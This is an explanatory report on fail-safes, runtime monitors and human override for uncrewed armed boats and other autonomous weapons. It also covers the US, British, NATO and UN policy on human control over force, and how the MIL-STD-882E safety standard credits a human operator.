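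Vehicles that fly on test ranges use similar logic, but their fail-safe can deliberately crash them. The Range Commanders Council's standard requires a remotely piloted vehicle with no autopilot to become unable to glide when it loses its control signal, so that it falls inside the cleared area. A vehicle with an autopilot may keep flying, and its designer may let the fail-safe act only when both the control signal and the separate termination signal are lost. The Council warns that some faults can prevent the equipment from recognising that it has lost a valid signal. On a boat, a faulty receiver that kept repeating the last heartbeat would have this effect, because the timer would never run out.

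A jammer that blocks the radio may also block the satellite navigation the boat needs to find its waiting area, so at least the last step of the fallback has to work without satellite navigation. Some missions, especially under water, include long planned silences. On these missions, the lost-link timer has to start when a scheduled contact is missed.

Simulation is a good way to test such logic because engineers can run it through thousands of link failures and add faults. They may find a combination that nobody considered, such as a link that returns for two seconds on every turn and resets the timer. But 3,000 simulated failures with no mistake support a reliability figure of 99.9% only for the kinds of failure that the simulator produces.

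### Why no safe state suits every case at sea

A safe state is the condition a system is designed to enter when it can no longer operate safely. For many machines on land, that means switching off. At sea, a stopped boat may block a shipping lane, and a 2-knot current will carry it 12 nautical miles in six hours. Anchoring works only in fairly shallow water, and circling uses fuel. A boat that returns home may bring a fire or a steering fault into a crowded harbour, or show an enemy where it came from. Sinking the boat on purpose keeps it out of enemy hands but destroys it and leaves a wreck.

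The right fallback therefore depends on where the boat is and what still works, and planners may have to change it several times along a route. Roa proposes a "Mission Consequence Analyzer" that would calculate whether the boat still had enough thrust, electrical power and steering to continue after a fault. A navy could use the same calculation to rule out fallbacks the boat could no longer perform.

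Capture is especially hard to design for. At about 11 p.m. on 29 August 2022, the US Navy saw a support ship of Iran's Revolutionary Guard towing a Saildrone Explorer, a wind-driven uncrewed boat about 7 metres long, in the Gulf. The patrol ship USS Thunderbolt responded from nearby and the Navy sent a helicopter from Bahrain, according to the US Naval Forces Central Command statement *U.S. Navy Foils Iranian Attempt to Capture Unmanned Vessel in Arabian Gulf* (2022). The defence publisher Janes (2022) quoted the Navy as saying the Iranian ship disconnected the tow line and left about four hours later.

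On 1 September, the Iranian frigate Jamaran took two more Saildrones out of the water in the Red Sea. NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022) puts the seizure at about 2 p.m. and the release at 8 a.m. the next day. Two US destroyers had gone to the scene and launched a helicopter each. The two sides disagree about the reason for the seizure. The US Navy said the boats were at least four nautical miles from the nearest traffic lane and had operated in the area for more than 200 days without incident. Janes cited Iranian media reports that the frigate had repeatedly found them in shipping lanes and warned their operator. An unnamed official quoted in the Daily Herald said cameras had gone missing from the boats.

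A control centre could not have freed a boat by remote command once it was under tow or on a frigate's deck. Recovery depended on crewed warships already nearby, and in the Red Sea it took 18 hours. The two Saildrones there were loitering in an assigned area, which is also a common lost-link action. Loitering makes a boat easier to find, both for its owner and for anyone else. These boats were unarmed and taking unclassified photographs, so Iran had less to gain from them than from a boat with weapons or secret sensors.

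### Runtime monitors

Some failures develop too quickly for an operator or a lost-link timer to respond. A runtime monitor handles them on board, usually with a design called Simplex. *GURU* traces the design to work by Sha in 2001 and lists later uses in flight control and spacecraft. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, whose safety nobody can guarantee, normally steers. A much simpler safe controller takes over in dangerous situations, and the monitor switches between them.

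The monitor has to switch to the safe controller early enough for that controller to succeed. Suppose a boat at 20 knots needs 60 metres to stop, its engines take 3 seconds to respond and the monitor checks for obstacles twice a second. The boat may travel up to 36 metres before it begins to slow. With another 15 metres for sensor error, the monitor should order a stop when an obstacle ahead comes within 111 metres. If engineers can prove only that the boat stops within 100 metres, that distance grows to 151 metres. The monitor will then stop the boat in narrow channels it could have passed through safely.

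In a Simplex design, the high-performance controller has only as much freedom as engineers can certify for the safe controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limit with a design that has several safe controllers and switches between them as conditions change. In path-tracking tests for mobile robots, the design stayed safe when the researchers injected faults and when the high-performance controller had learned by imitation.

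Most monitors check only for immediate dangers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a framework that also checks whether a vehicle could still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget after a command. Boats need a similar check because a detour that avoids every ship may still leave too little fuel for the return trip in the lost-link plan.

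The standards body ASTM International covers this approach for aircraft in practice F3269, on keeping complex functions within safe bounds by monitoring them in operation. NASA developed collision-avoidance software with that practice in mind, according to LeClair, Stone and Winiecki's report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (2024).

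### When the machine overrides the pilot

Auto GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters, applies similar logic to an aircraft with a human pilot. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The pilot does not need to act but can override the system.

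Between 1992 and 2004, US Air Force F-16s that had nothing wrong with them crashed into terrain 34 times, with 24 deaths (Fabara, 2012). Before the automatic ground collision avoidance system entered service, a test team flew 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lockheed Martin says the system has saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures in December 2026 when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Navy also plans to fit it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week.

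Some of these saves are very convincing. In one, a student pilot had passed out and the jet was falling towards the ground when the system levelled the wings and began to pull up. The pilot came round during the recovery and helped complete it. But a list of saves omits needless activations and crashes that the system failed to prevent. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), gives a slightly lower count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, along with an estimate that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind. The number of saves alone cannot confirm that estimate.

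LeClair and colleagues, some of whom had tested Auto GCAS on F-16s and F-35s, list three design rules: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Interference matters because pilots often ignore or switch off warning systems that give too many false alarms. Auto GCAS avoids most false alarms by waiting until the last moment to act. By then, the probability that the pilot is making a fatal mistake is close to 1, which is above the override threshold even if a needless override would do serious harm.

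A fighter can wait that long because it can pull up hard. Autopilots in civil aircraft generally stay below 2 g, so they have to act earlier or choose from several escape routes. LeClair and colleagues tested such a system in 53 flights of a light aircraft. It rarely activated needlessly, but the tests exposed critical deficiencies in the NASA software. The researchers recommend keeping collision avoidance separate from the autopilot's limits, so that a wrong command could produce only a normal rate of turn or climb. They also recommend giving the pilot a way to disconnect the system.

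The record is encouraging for boats, but the aircraft only has to avoid mountains, which do not move and are on the map it carries. The nearest equivalent at sea would be a monitor that uses a chart and a depth sounder to prevent grounding. Avoiding other vessels is harder because they change course and some barely show up on radar.

### What a proof covers

Testing covers the cases that somebody tries. Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a design has a stated property in every case its model allows. For the boat's monitor, engineers would have to prove three things:

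- The boat starts in a state from which the safe controller can stop it in time.
- At each check, the monitor leaves the main controller in charge only if the boat will still be in such a state at the next check.
- Once the safe controller takes over, it avoids every obstacle until the boat has stopped.

If all three hold, the boat will never hit an obstacle in the monitor's data, however badly the main controller behaves, so engineers do not have to prove anything about the main controller. This is a great advantage because complete verification of realistic systems with machine-learned parts is still out of reach, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026).

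The proof assumes that the boat brakes as the model predicts, that the computer finishes its checks on time and that the monitor receives data on every obstacle. The last assumption fails if the software classifies the unlit fishing boat's echo as waves. The monitor then has nothing to check, and the boats can collide even though the proof contains no error. A separate camera would help, as would a rule that treats every unexplained echo as an obstacle, although the rule would cause more needless stops.

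Another mathematical tool, the control barrier function, limits how fast a boat may approach danger. Engineers define a quantity *h* that is positive when the boat is safe, such as its distance from another vessel minus 100 metres. The controller may then choose only actions that satisfy

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*a* × *h*,

where *a* is a constant. If *a* is 0.05 per second, the boat may close at 10 metres a second when it is 300 metres away, at 5 when it is 200 metres away and at 1 when it is 120 metres away. It never comes closer than 100 metres, provided that it can always slow down or turn as quickly as the rule demands.

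With several vessels, the proof also needs an assumption about what the others will do. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) notes that early work on groups of vehicles commonly assumed that every vehicle followed the specified control rule and cooperated. That may be true of a navy's own boats, but a ferry captain does not know the rule, and an enemy may try to exploit it.

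Proving that a boat obeys the international collision regulations is harder still, because the regulations were written for people. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) points out that terms such as "safe distance" have no standard numerical definition. An engineer has to choose a number before proving anything. Even if the proof then shows that the boat keeps 500 metres away, a court or an experienced captain may still decide that was too close.

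### Checking orders before departure

A monitor limits what a boat does from second to second, but a commander also needs to limit the mission as a whole, especially if the boat will be out of contact. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020) presents work at the US Naval Postgraduate School on writing mission orders that both officers and computers can read. The orders consist of goals, such as searching an area or meeting another vessel, and constraints that people set on how the vehicle may pursue them. Each goal has one next step for success and another for failure. In one example, a vehicle searches area A, then takes samples there if the search succeeds or goes on to search area B if it fails. Every branch eventually leads to a recovery position.

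Software then checks the orders against logical rules, including one that a mission must start with exactly one goal. The check is meant to find gaps and contradictions before departure, such as an order to search an area that the same orders forbid the vehicle to enter. An officer must also review the mission and be able to say "yes I understand and approve". Brutzman argues that if the officer cannot, the mission probably needs clearer orders anyway.

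The project's logic cannot express two of the most important rules. The first is that a vehicle may perform a mission only if it can identify all the mission's constraints, and the second is that it must be able to accomplish all the mission's goals. The checker might therefore confirm that an order to stay away from hospital ships is consistent with the rest of the mission, even if the boat's cameras cannot recognise a hospital ship at night. Someone has to test the cameras to find that out. In 2020 the project was still building and testing its example missions, so the work shows how orders can be checked but not how many bad orders the checks would catch in a working fleet.

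### Protecting the override channel

An enemy who could forge a radio stop command could halt a whole group of a warship's boats and capture them, so each boat has to authenticate every command. In a typical scheme, the station and the boat share a secret key, which the station uses to calculate a code for each message. The boat rejects any message whose code does not match. A counter or time stamp in the message lets the boat also reject a genuine stop command that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

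Authentication cannot prevent jamming. An attacker who cannot forge a command can still block the heartbeats and trigger the lost-link plan, so a navy should choose a plan it could tolerate an enemy triggering at will. Sending every boat to the same waiting area would be a poor choice, because the enemy would soon learn where to find them.

Security measures can also lock out the legitimate operator, for example if a key expires or the boat's clock drifts. Crews can reduce that risk by sending an authenticated test stop before each departure. The software on the stop path needs protection too. The Range Commanders Council prohibits hidden features and "backdoors" in flight termination software, and requires independent reviewers to check it before a range approves the system.

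An attacker who takes over a control station that holds valid keys can send commands that the boat will accept as genuine. Requiring a second person to approve each command would make this harder, but it would add seconds to an emergency stop. A navy might therefore require two people to restart a boat or arm its weapon, but let one person stop it.

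## What military policy requires of human control over force

Engineers can give an armed boat a separate stop radio, a runtime monitor and a lost-link plan, but policy determines whether they must. The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which the department replaced in January 2023 with a new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The central rule in both versions is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. A commander can exercise some of that judgment before launch, by choosing the weapon, the area and the time.

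### What the directive demands of designers

The 2023 directive sets more specific requirements for parts of an intervention. A weapon's displays must be clear to trained operators and give transparent feedback on its status, for instance by showing which actions the operator must take and which the system will take itself. This helps operators notice and understand a problem. Operators must also have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Weapons that use AI also fall under the department's ethical principles, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

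The directive sets no numerical limits for these requirements. It doesn't specify a maximum delay or minimum reliability for a deactivation command, or require the command to work after launch. By contrast, a termination system on a US test range needs a predicted reliability of 0.999, so the rule for stopping a missile may be stricter in a test than in war.

The directive comes closest to setting a performance standard in its definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Operators must be able to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has failed. An engineer could turn this into a time limit for stopping the weapon. If a gun fires 50 rounds a second and a stop command takes two seconds to work, the gun will fire another 100 rounds, and someone has to judge whether that is acceptable where the gun will be used. But the directive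 doesn't require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised.

### Why the directive does not require a human in the loop

The directive does not require a human in the loop, and the phrase appears nowhere in it, though many people, including some in the Pentagon, believe it does. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements in the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, said that existing policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. He was "simply wrong", according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. Five years later, a defence official made the same mistake, telling the news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That may accurately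 describe how US forces operate, but the directive would let them operate differently.

The directive requires extra approval for many autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before the armed forces field it. They check that its design allows appropriate human judgement and takes account of risks to anyone or anything that is not a target. Before fielding, they also check that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Horowitz told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

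Many weapons are exempt from this senior review. Suppose a navy puts a machine gun on an uncrewed patrol boat:

- If the gun fires only at targets that an operator has selected, it is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.
- If it picks out incoming drones and fires at them by itself to defend the boat, while an operator watches and can stop it, it is autonomous but still needs no senior review. This exemption covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. A crewed speedboat is a harder case, since firing at the boat also means firing at its crew.
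- If the boat goes looking for enemy vessels and the gun selects them by itself, it needs both reviews, even if an operator can override it.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what counts as selecting a target. An operator may select a whole group, such as a particular flotilla, but not a general class, such as every tank of one model. Just Security describes a case this definition does not settle. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones search for the individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected. The same problem would arise at sea if a flotilla dispersed among fishing boats.

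In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews altogether.

### What changed in 2023

Most of the 2023 changes were what Horowitz called "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", but two matter a great deal for uncrewed vessels. One widened the exemption for defensive weapons, and the other removed a clause on broken communications.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
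|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those protecting crewed bases and platforms | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Lost link on an uncrewed platform | A semi-autonomous weapon must not select and engage new targets | No equivalent clause |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception, though a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews |

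The definitions retain part of the old protection against a lost link. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no autonomous mode. A weapon that waits for an operator's choice while the link works, but has an autonomous mode for when the link fails, would therefore need senior review unless another exemption applied.

Another exemption may well apply, because since 2023 a supervised gun that defends an uncrewed boat has not needed the review. But the gun's supervisor usually depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam during an attack, when the gun is most likely to be firing. The directive requires designers to minimise the consequences of failures, including those caused by jamming and degraded communications, but it doesn't require the gun to stop firing when the link is lost. Its rule about breaking off an engagement applies only when the engagement would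 exceed the intended limits. One boat's gun might therefore stop firing ten seconds after losing contact while another's kept firing for 20 minutes inside an approved zone, and both could comply. A navy that wants the gun to stop when it loses contact should specify this in the contract.

### The revision ordered in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public one. The Pentagon may have issued an update internally, and the memorandum calls for a classified annex, so some of the new rules could stay secret.

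The memorandum gives some idea of what a revision might contain. It requires AI for national security to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. The requirement covers far more than weapons, but it sets no time limit and doesn't specify who must be able to act.

The memorandum is clearer about who must not have that power. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. For an uncrewed boat, this would rule out a remote shutdown that the manufacturer could use on its own, even one meant for safety. Nguyen and Horowitz describe the background to this rule in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the use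 of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Horowitz sees more continuity than change in the memorandum and thinks the directive was due for an update anyway. He told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about a revision because he trusts the military to prioritise reliable weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, fears that the Pentagon will move too fast and that taking humans out of decisions to kill will make it easier to go to war. Nobody outside the government has seen the revision, so neither view can be checked against it.

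The Pentagon's plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command do not settle the question either. The main milestones Vincent reports concern careers in robotics, acquisition powers and the choice of a commander. The command is due to start work by October 2027. If the 2023 rules still apply then, its commander, like any combatant commander, will have to use each weapon in line with how it was tested and approved.

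### What Congress may add

Some members of Congress want firmer requirements in law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds conditions. Weapons would have to:

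- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include methods for intervention or termination;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The condition on intervention goes further than the directive, which includes the ability to end an engagement only in its definition of supervised weapons. A strict reading of the condition could exclude a missile that nobody can call back after launch, unless a decision before launch counts as intervention. The condition on manual control is hard to guarantee on an uncrewed boat, because an operator can take over only if the communications link works.

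The committee accepted autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its draft would also write the existing senior review into law and forbid using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's testing office, which faces a large budget cut, would have to check that autonomous weapons work against realistic opponents. The draft still doesn't define the human judgement it requires.

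The committee also wanted a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be one of the most useful parts of the draft, because rules alone don't reveal what happens in practice. Directive 3000.09 doesn't record how often a stop command works or how many weapons have received a waiver, and it doesn't require the Pentagon to publish the results of its reviews. Practice may be looser than the rule, or stricter, as with Anduril's Altius drones, whose operators reportedly approve each attack. Near-miss records would give some evidence of which is true. They would also help engineers estimate how often the software is wrong, which an operator needs to know to apply an override threshold.

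It is unclear how much of this will become law. The House and Senate's compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. The section headings in its procurement and research titles don't mention human judgement or a repository of autonomous-weapon incidents, but negotiators may still have kept these provisions, since defence bills often put such rules in later titles. Section 226, in the research title, is headed "Operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels", which could cover anything from navigation to how long a vessel must work without contact. The heading alone is therefore not evidence that Congress will require a means of human intervention.

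### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI. The governability principle calls for the ability to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways. It closely resembles the American principle and likewise sets no deadline or reliability figure.

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can be a decision made before launch, so the policy does not guarantee that an operator can interrupt an attack. The 2022 policy justified this flexibility with a naval example, in which a ship under attack by hypersonic weapons may have to open fire faster than a person could react. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, is its main instrument for putting its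 ethical principles for AI into practice.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced any binding requirement. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular types of arms. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, members gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The member states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

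A majority had first backed a stronger proposal, to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about 2 a.m. on the last night the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3.30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions had gone. Løvold, who clearly favours a treaty, thinks states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks.

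The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Russia's argument has some merit on interrupting attacks. Article 57 of the 1977 Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. But this duty achieves little if attackers cannot learn of the mistake or communicate with the weapon, and the article sets no technical requirement that they be able to do both.

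Supporters of a binding instrument, led by a group of seven states including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, argue that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating such an instrument. The convention works by consensus, so these states cannot outvote the opponents, and Russia or the United States could also block a binding text in 2028.

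### "Appropriate" judgement or "meaningful" control

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", while the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate" human judgement. According to Just Security, neither term has an agreed definition. Critics of the American wording object that the rule is hard to break because "appropriate" is undefined. For example, the directive does not establish whether an operator who has five seconds to approve each of 100 targets is exercising an appropriate level of judgement.

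The vagueness is deliberate. In 2016 the US mission to the UN explained that the right level of human judgement changes with the environment a weapon operates in. This is a good argument against one fixed rule for all weapons. Requiring a person to approve every shot would make a boat searching a crowded harbour safer, but a ship's gun could then fire too late to stop a missile.

Jamming gives defenders of the wording another argument, because an enemy could use it to disable any weapon that had to stop when it lost contact with its operator. Armed forces already use weapons that work without a link. According to Ukrainian intelligence, the V2U drone that Russia deployed in February 2025 can operate where radio control is impossible. It can reportedly also select and attack targets by itself. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb that June, operators still chose the final targets, but the drones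 could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal. A weapon can therefore keep operating without a link and still attack only targets that a human has selected.

Where a live override is impossible, a human can exercise judgement in advance by limiting the time and area in which the system operates and the kind of target it may attack. How well this works depends on how tight the limits are. After half an hour without contact, a boat that moves at 20 knots could be anywhere within 10 nautical miles of its last known position, a circle of about 314 square nautical miles. After an hour, the circle is four times as large. Even if the commander checked the area before the mission, a ferry could have entered it since. Limits set in advance are a reasonable substitute for an override during a short engagement in empty water, but a poor one on a long patrol near a port.

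No single level of control suits every weapon, as the defenders say, but that is no reason to leave the level undefined for a particular weapon. The Pentagon's reviewers could require each application to specify who can stop the weapon, how quickly and reliably the command works, and how long the weapon may keep attacking without a communications link. Testers could check these figures for both a Phalanx and a patrol boat, even though the figures would be very different.

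## How platforms are certified and what credit a human operator earns

Someone must decide whether an uncrewed boat is safe enough to leave harbour and how much safer an operator makes it, whatever policy requires of its weapons. US programmes base that decision on the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a 2012 safety standard for every kind of military system.

The standard rates each possible accident by severity and probability. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, and critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability or put three or more people in hospital. Two lower categories cover less serious harm. Probability runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A catastrophic accident likely to happen at some point in a boat's life is a high risk, and even an improbable one is a medium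 risk.

An operator can make a fatal accident less likely, but usually not improbable. If faulty steering software alone would give a boat a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fatal collision, the operator would have to miss fewer than one in 1,000 of the software's errors to make the collision improbable. An operator who must complete five steps, each with a 95% chance of success, would succeed about 77% of the time and reduce the chance of a fatal collision only to about 1 in 4,300.

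That calculation also needs a failure rate for the software, which is hard to find. Engineers can use the records of similar pumps to estimate how often a pump will fail, but most software is specific to one system and has no such history. The standard therefore uses the severity of the accident and the software's degree of control over the hardware to set how thoroughly a programme must examine the software.

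### Software control categories

The degree of control depends largely on whether a person or a device can catch a fault in time. The standard has five categories:

1. **Autonomous:** the software controls hazardous hardware, and nothing can detect a fault and safely intervene in time to prevent an accident.
2. **Semi-autonomous:** the software controls the hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to detect a fault and intervene.
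3. **Redundant fault tolerant:** the software issues a command that a person or another device must complete, and several independent protections guard against each hazardous condition.
4. **Influential:** the software gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator does not have to act to avoid an accident.
5. **No safety impact:** the software neither controls anything hazardous nor provides safety information.

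These labels differ from those in Directive 3000.09. A gun that picks its own targets while an operator watches is autonomous under the directive, but its software could be semi-autonomous under the safety standard if the operator has time to stop it. A human on the loop can therefore move software from category 1 to category 2 at best. Category 3 requires something closer to a human in the loop, along with the independent protections.

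Severity and control category together determine a software criticality index from 1 to 5. At index 1, a programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires no safety work.

The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) explains that the index uses a hazard's severity before any mitigation. A programme therefore cannot rate a collision as less severe on the grounds that an operator might prevent it. The operator affects the index only through the control category, and the guide calls an accurate assessment of that category "imperative".

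### A collision with and without an operator

Suppose an uncrewed boat's software steers it around traffic. Under the joint guide, an analyst considers what would happen if this function did not run, gave the wrong result, ran out of sequence or ran at the wrong time. A turn that comes ten seconds late can be as deadly as no turn, so the worst result in each case is a fatal collision with a crewed boat, and the severity is catastrophic. The table shows how the index then depends on the operator's role, with a less severe hazard for comparison.

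| Who or what can prevent the accident | Control category | Index if it could kill | Index if it is critical but not fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An independent safeguard has time to intervene | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The operator must complete each command, with independent backups | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| The software only informs, and no operator action is needed | 4 | 3 | 4 |

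If nobody can intervene, the steering software is in category 1 and has index 1. If the programme adds an operator ashore with a camera feed and a separate stop radio, and shows that the operator has time to use them, the software moves to category 2 but its index is still 1. A human on the loop therefore does not reduce the software testing required when an accident could kill someone.

To earn a reduction, the programme would have to change how the boat works. The software might propose each turn and wait for the operator to confirm it, with a radar alarm and a runtime monitor as independent protection. That arrangement could qualify for category 3 and index 2, which would let the programme skip the code analysis.

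A programme that adds an operator to reduce testing may end up doing more, because the operator's display software may also need examining. If the operator has to act immediately on what a display shows, the standard puts the display software in category 2 as well, because a frozen picture could let the collision happen. That gives the display software index 1, so its code needs the same analysis as the steering software.

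The standard also ranks protections from most to least effective: removing the hazard, changing the design, adding safety devices, adding warnings and, last, using signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Programmes should avoid relying only on the last group to protect against a catastrophic or critical accident. A trained operator watching a video feed with no alarms belongs mostly in that group. A runtime monitor that stops the boat is a safety device, which ranks two places higher.

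### When the operator is less reliable than assumed

Suppose a programme puts its steering software in category 3 because an operator confirms every turn. In service, the software proposes a turn every minute and is nearly always right. After a month, the operators show automation bias, confirming turns without checking the camera. Their confirmation no longer protects anyone, so the software should have had the code analysis that the programme skipped.

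In the earlier example, software makes 100 dangerous errors a year and operators miss 23 of them. If the safety case were based on operators catching 95, the predicted number of uncorrected errors would be only five. A code analysis that removed half the errors would have cut the real number to about 12, but the programme skipped the analysis because it trusted the operators.

The problem would not appear in the records. When a programme leaves out work that its index requires, it must document the omission as a risk, which is high for index 1 and serious for index 2. The programme manager then has to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk, and a representative of the users must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. But a programme that has given its software the wrong index can finish every task that index requires. It then has no omission to document, so nobody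 has to decide whether to accept the risk.

The definitions allow this mistake because they require time to intervene in Category 2 but don't specify how often an intervention must succeed. A certifier should therefore ask for measurements, such as how long operators take to intervene near the end of a night watch while supervising as many boats as they will in service, and how often the stop command reaches the boat. The standard requires programmes to keep reviewing risks after a system enters service, including when its users or missions change. If a navy later gives each operator six boats instead of four, the operators should lose their credit until someone has measured their performance again.

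Authorities can approve their own versions of the tables. One US Air Force test centre, for example, treats serious software risks as high. According to its rules, the standard's current edition, the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), still numbers the control categories from 1 to 5. A US Department of Defense working group is responsible for reviewing and updating the standard. An update would be a good opportunity to add a success rate for interventions.

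### The Pentagon's safety precepts

The general standard gives designers of uncrewed boats little guidance on what an intervention should look like. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) provides some, in 36 short rules for programme managers, operators and designers. The rules are recommendations, but a programme should record any departure from them and have the appropriate authority approve the added risk. One principle, especially useful for judging how much credit an operator deserves, is that the design of an uncrewed system must supply redundant protection where a crew would have prevented a failure.

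Operators should be able to take control of the system and abort its mission. The guide recommends keeping the abort function separate from the AI software, possibly with its own command path. If one boat does not respond to a group stop command, the operator should be able to stop it individually. However, the precepts on taking control and aborting apply only where "appropriate and feasible". A designer could argue that taking control is not feasible beyond radio range, and the guide accepts that this will sometimes be true.

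When two operators transfer control, the one giving it up should keep control until the other confirms receiving all the data needed to operate the craft. The guide calls for them to establish two-way communication first. It lists several reasons for a transfer, including too much work for one operator, a craft moving out of radio range and an attack on the control station. An attack is the hardest to plan for because a damaged station may be unable to complete the transfer. Another operator may then have to take control without a handover, so the craft needs a secure way to accept a new controller when the old one is not responding.

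If a craft unexpectedly loses contact for a set time, it should enter a safe state and the control station should alert the operator. In one of the guide's examples, a drone loses its link just after an operator orders it to fire, and then starts flying home. When the link returns, the drone and its weapons should be in the state the plan calls for. The guide suggests considering an expiry time for safety-critical commands, which would help prevent a firing order from taking effect late.

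In another example, the steering cable of an unmanned craft snapped at sea. The craft detected the failure and entered its preset safe state, spinning in circles until it ran out of fuel. The guide notes that a remote shut-off switch would have been an alternative. Because the craft had followed its design, it would have passed a test that only checked whether it entered the safe state. A certifier also needs to consider how that state affects nearby boats.

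The guide also recommends that a system detect when whoever is controlling it is performing badly, and alert the operator or commander. Few safety rules consider that a controller's performance can decline in service. For a human operator, a control centre might track how long each person takes to acknowledge alerts and call for a replacement when they slow down.

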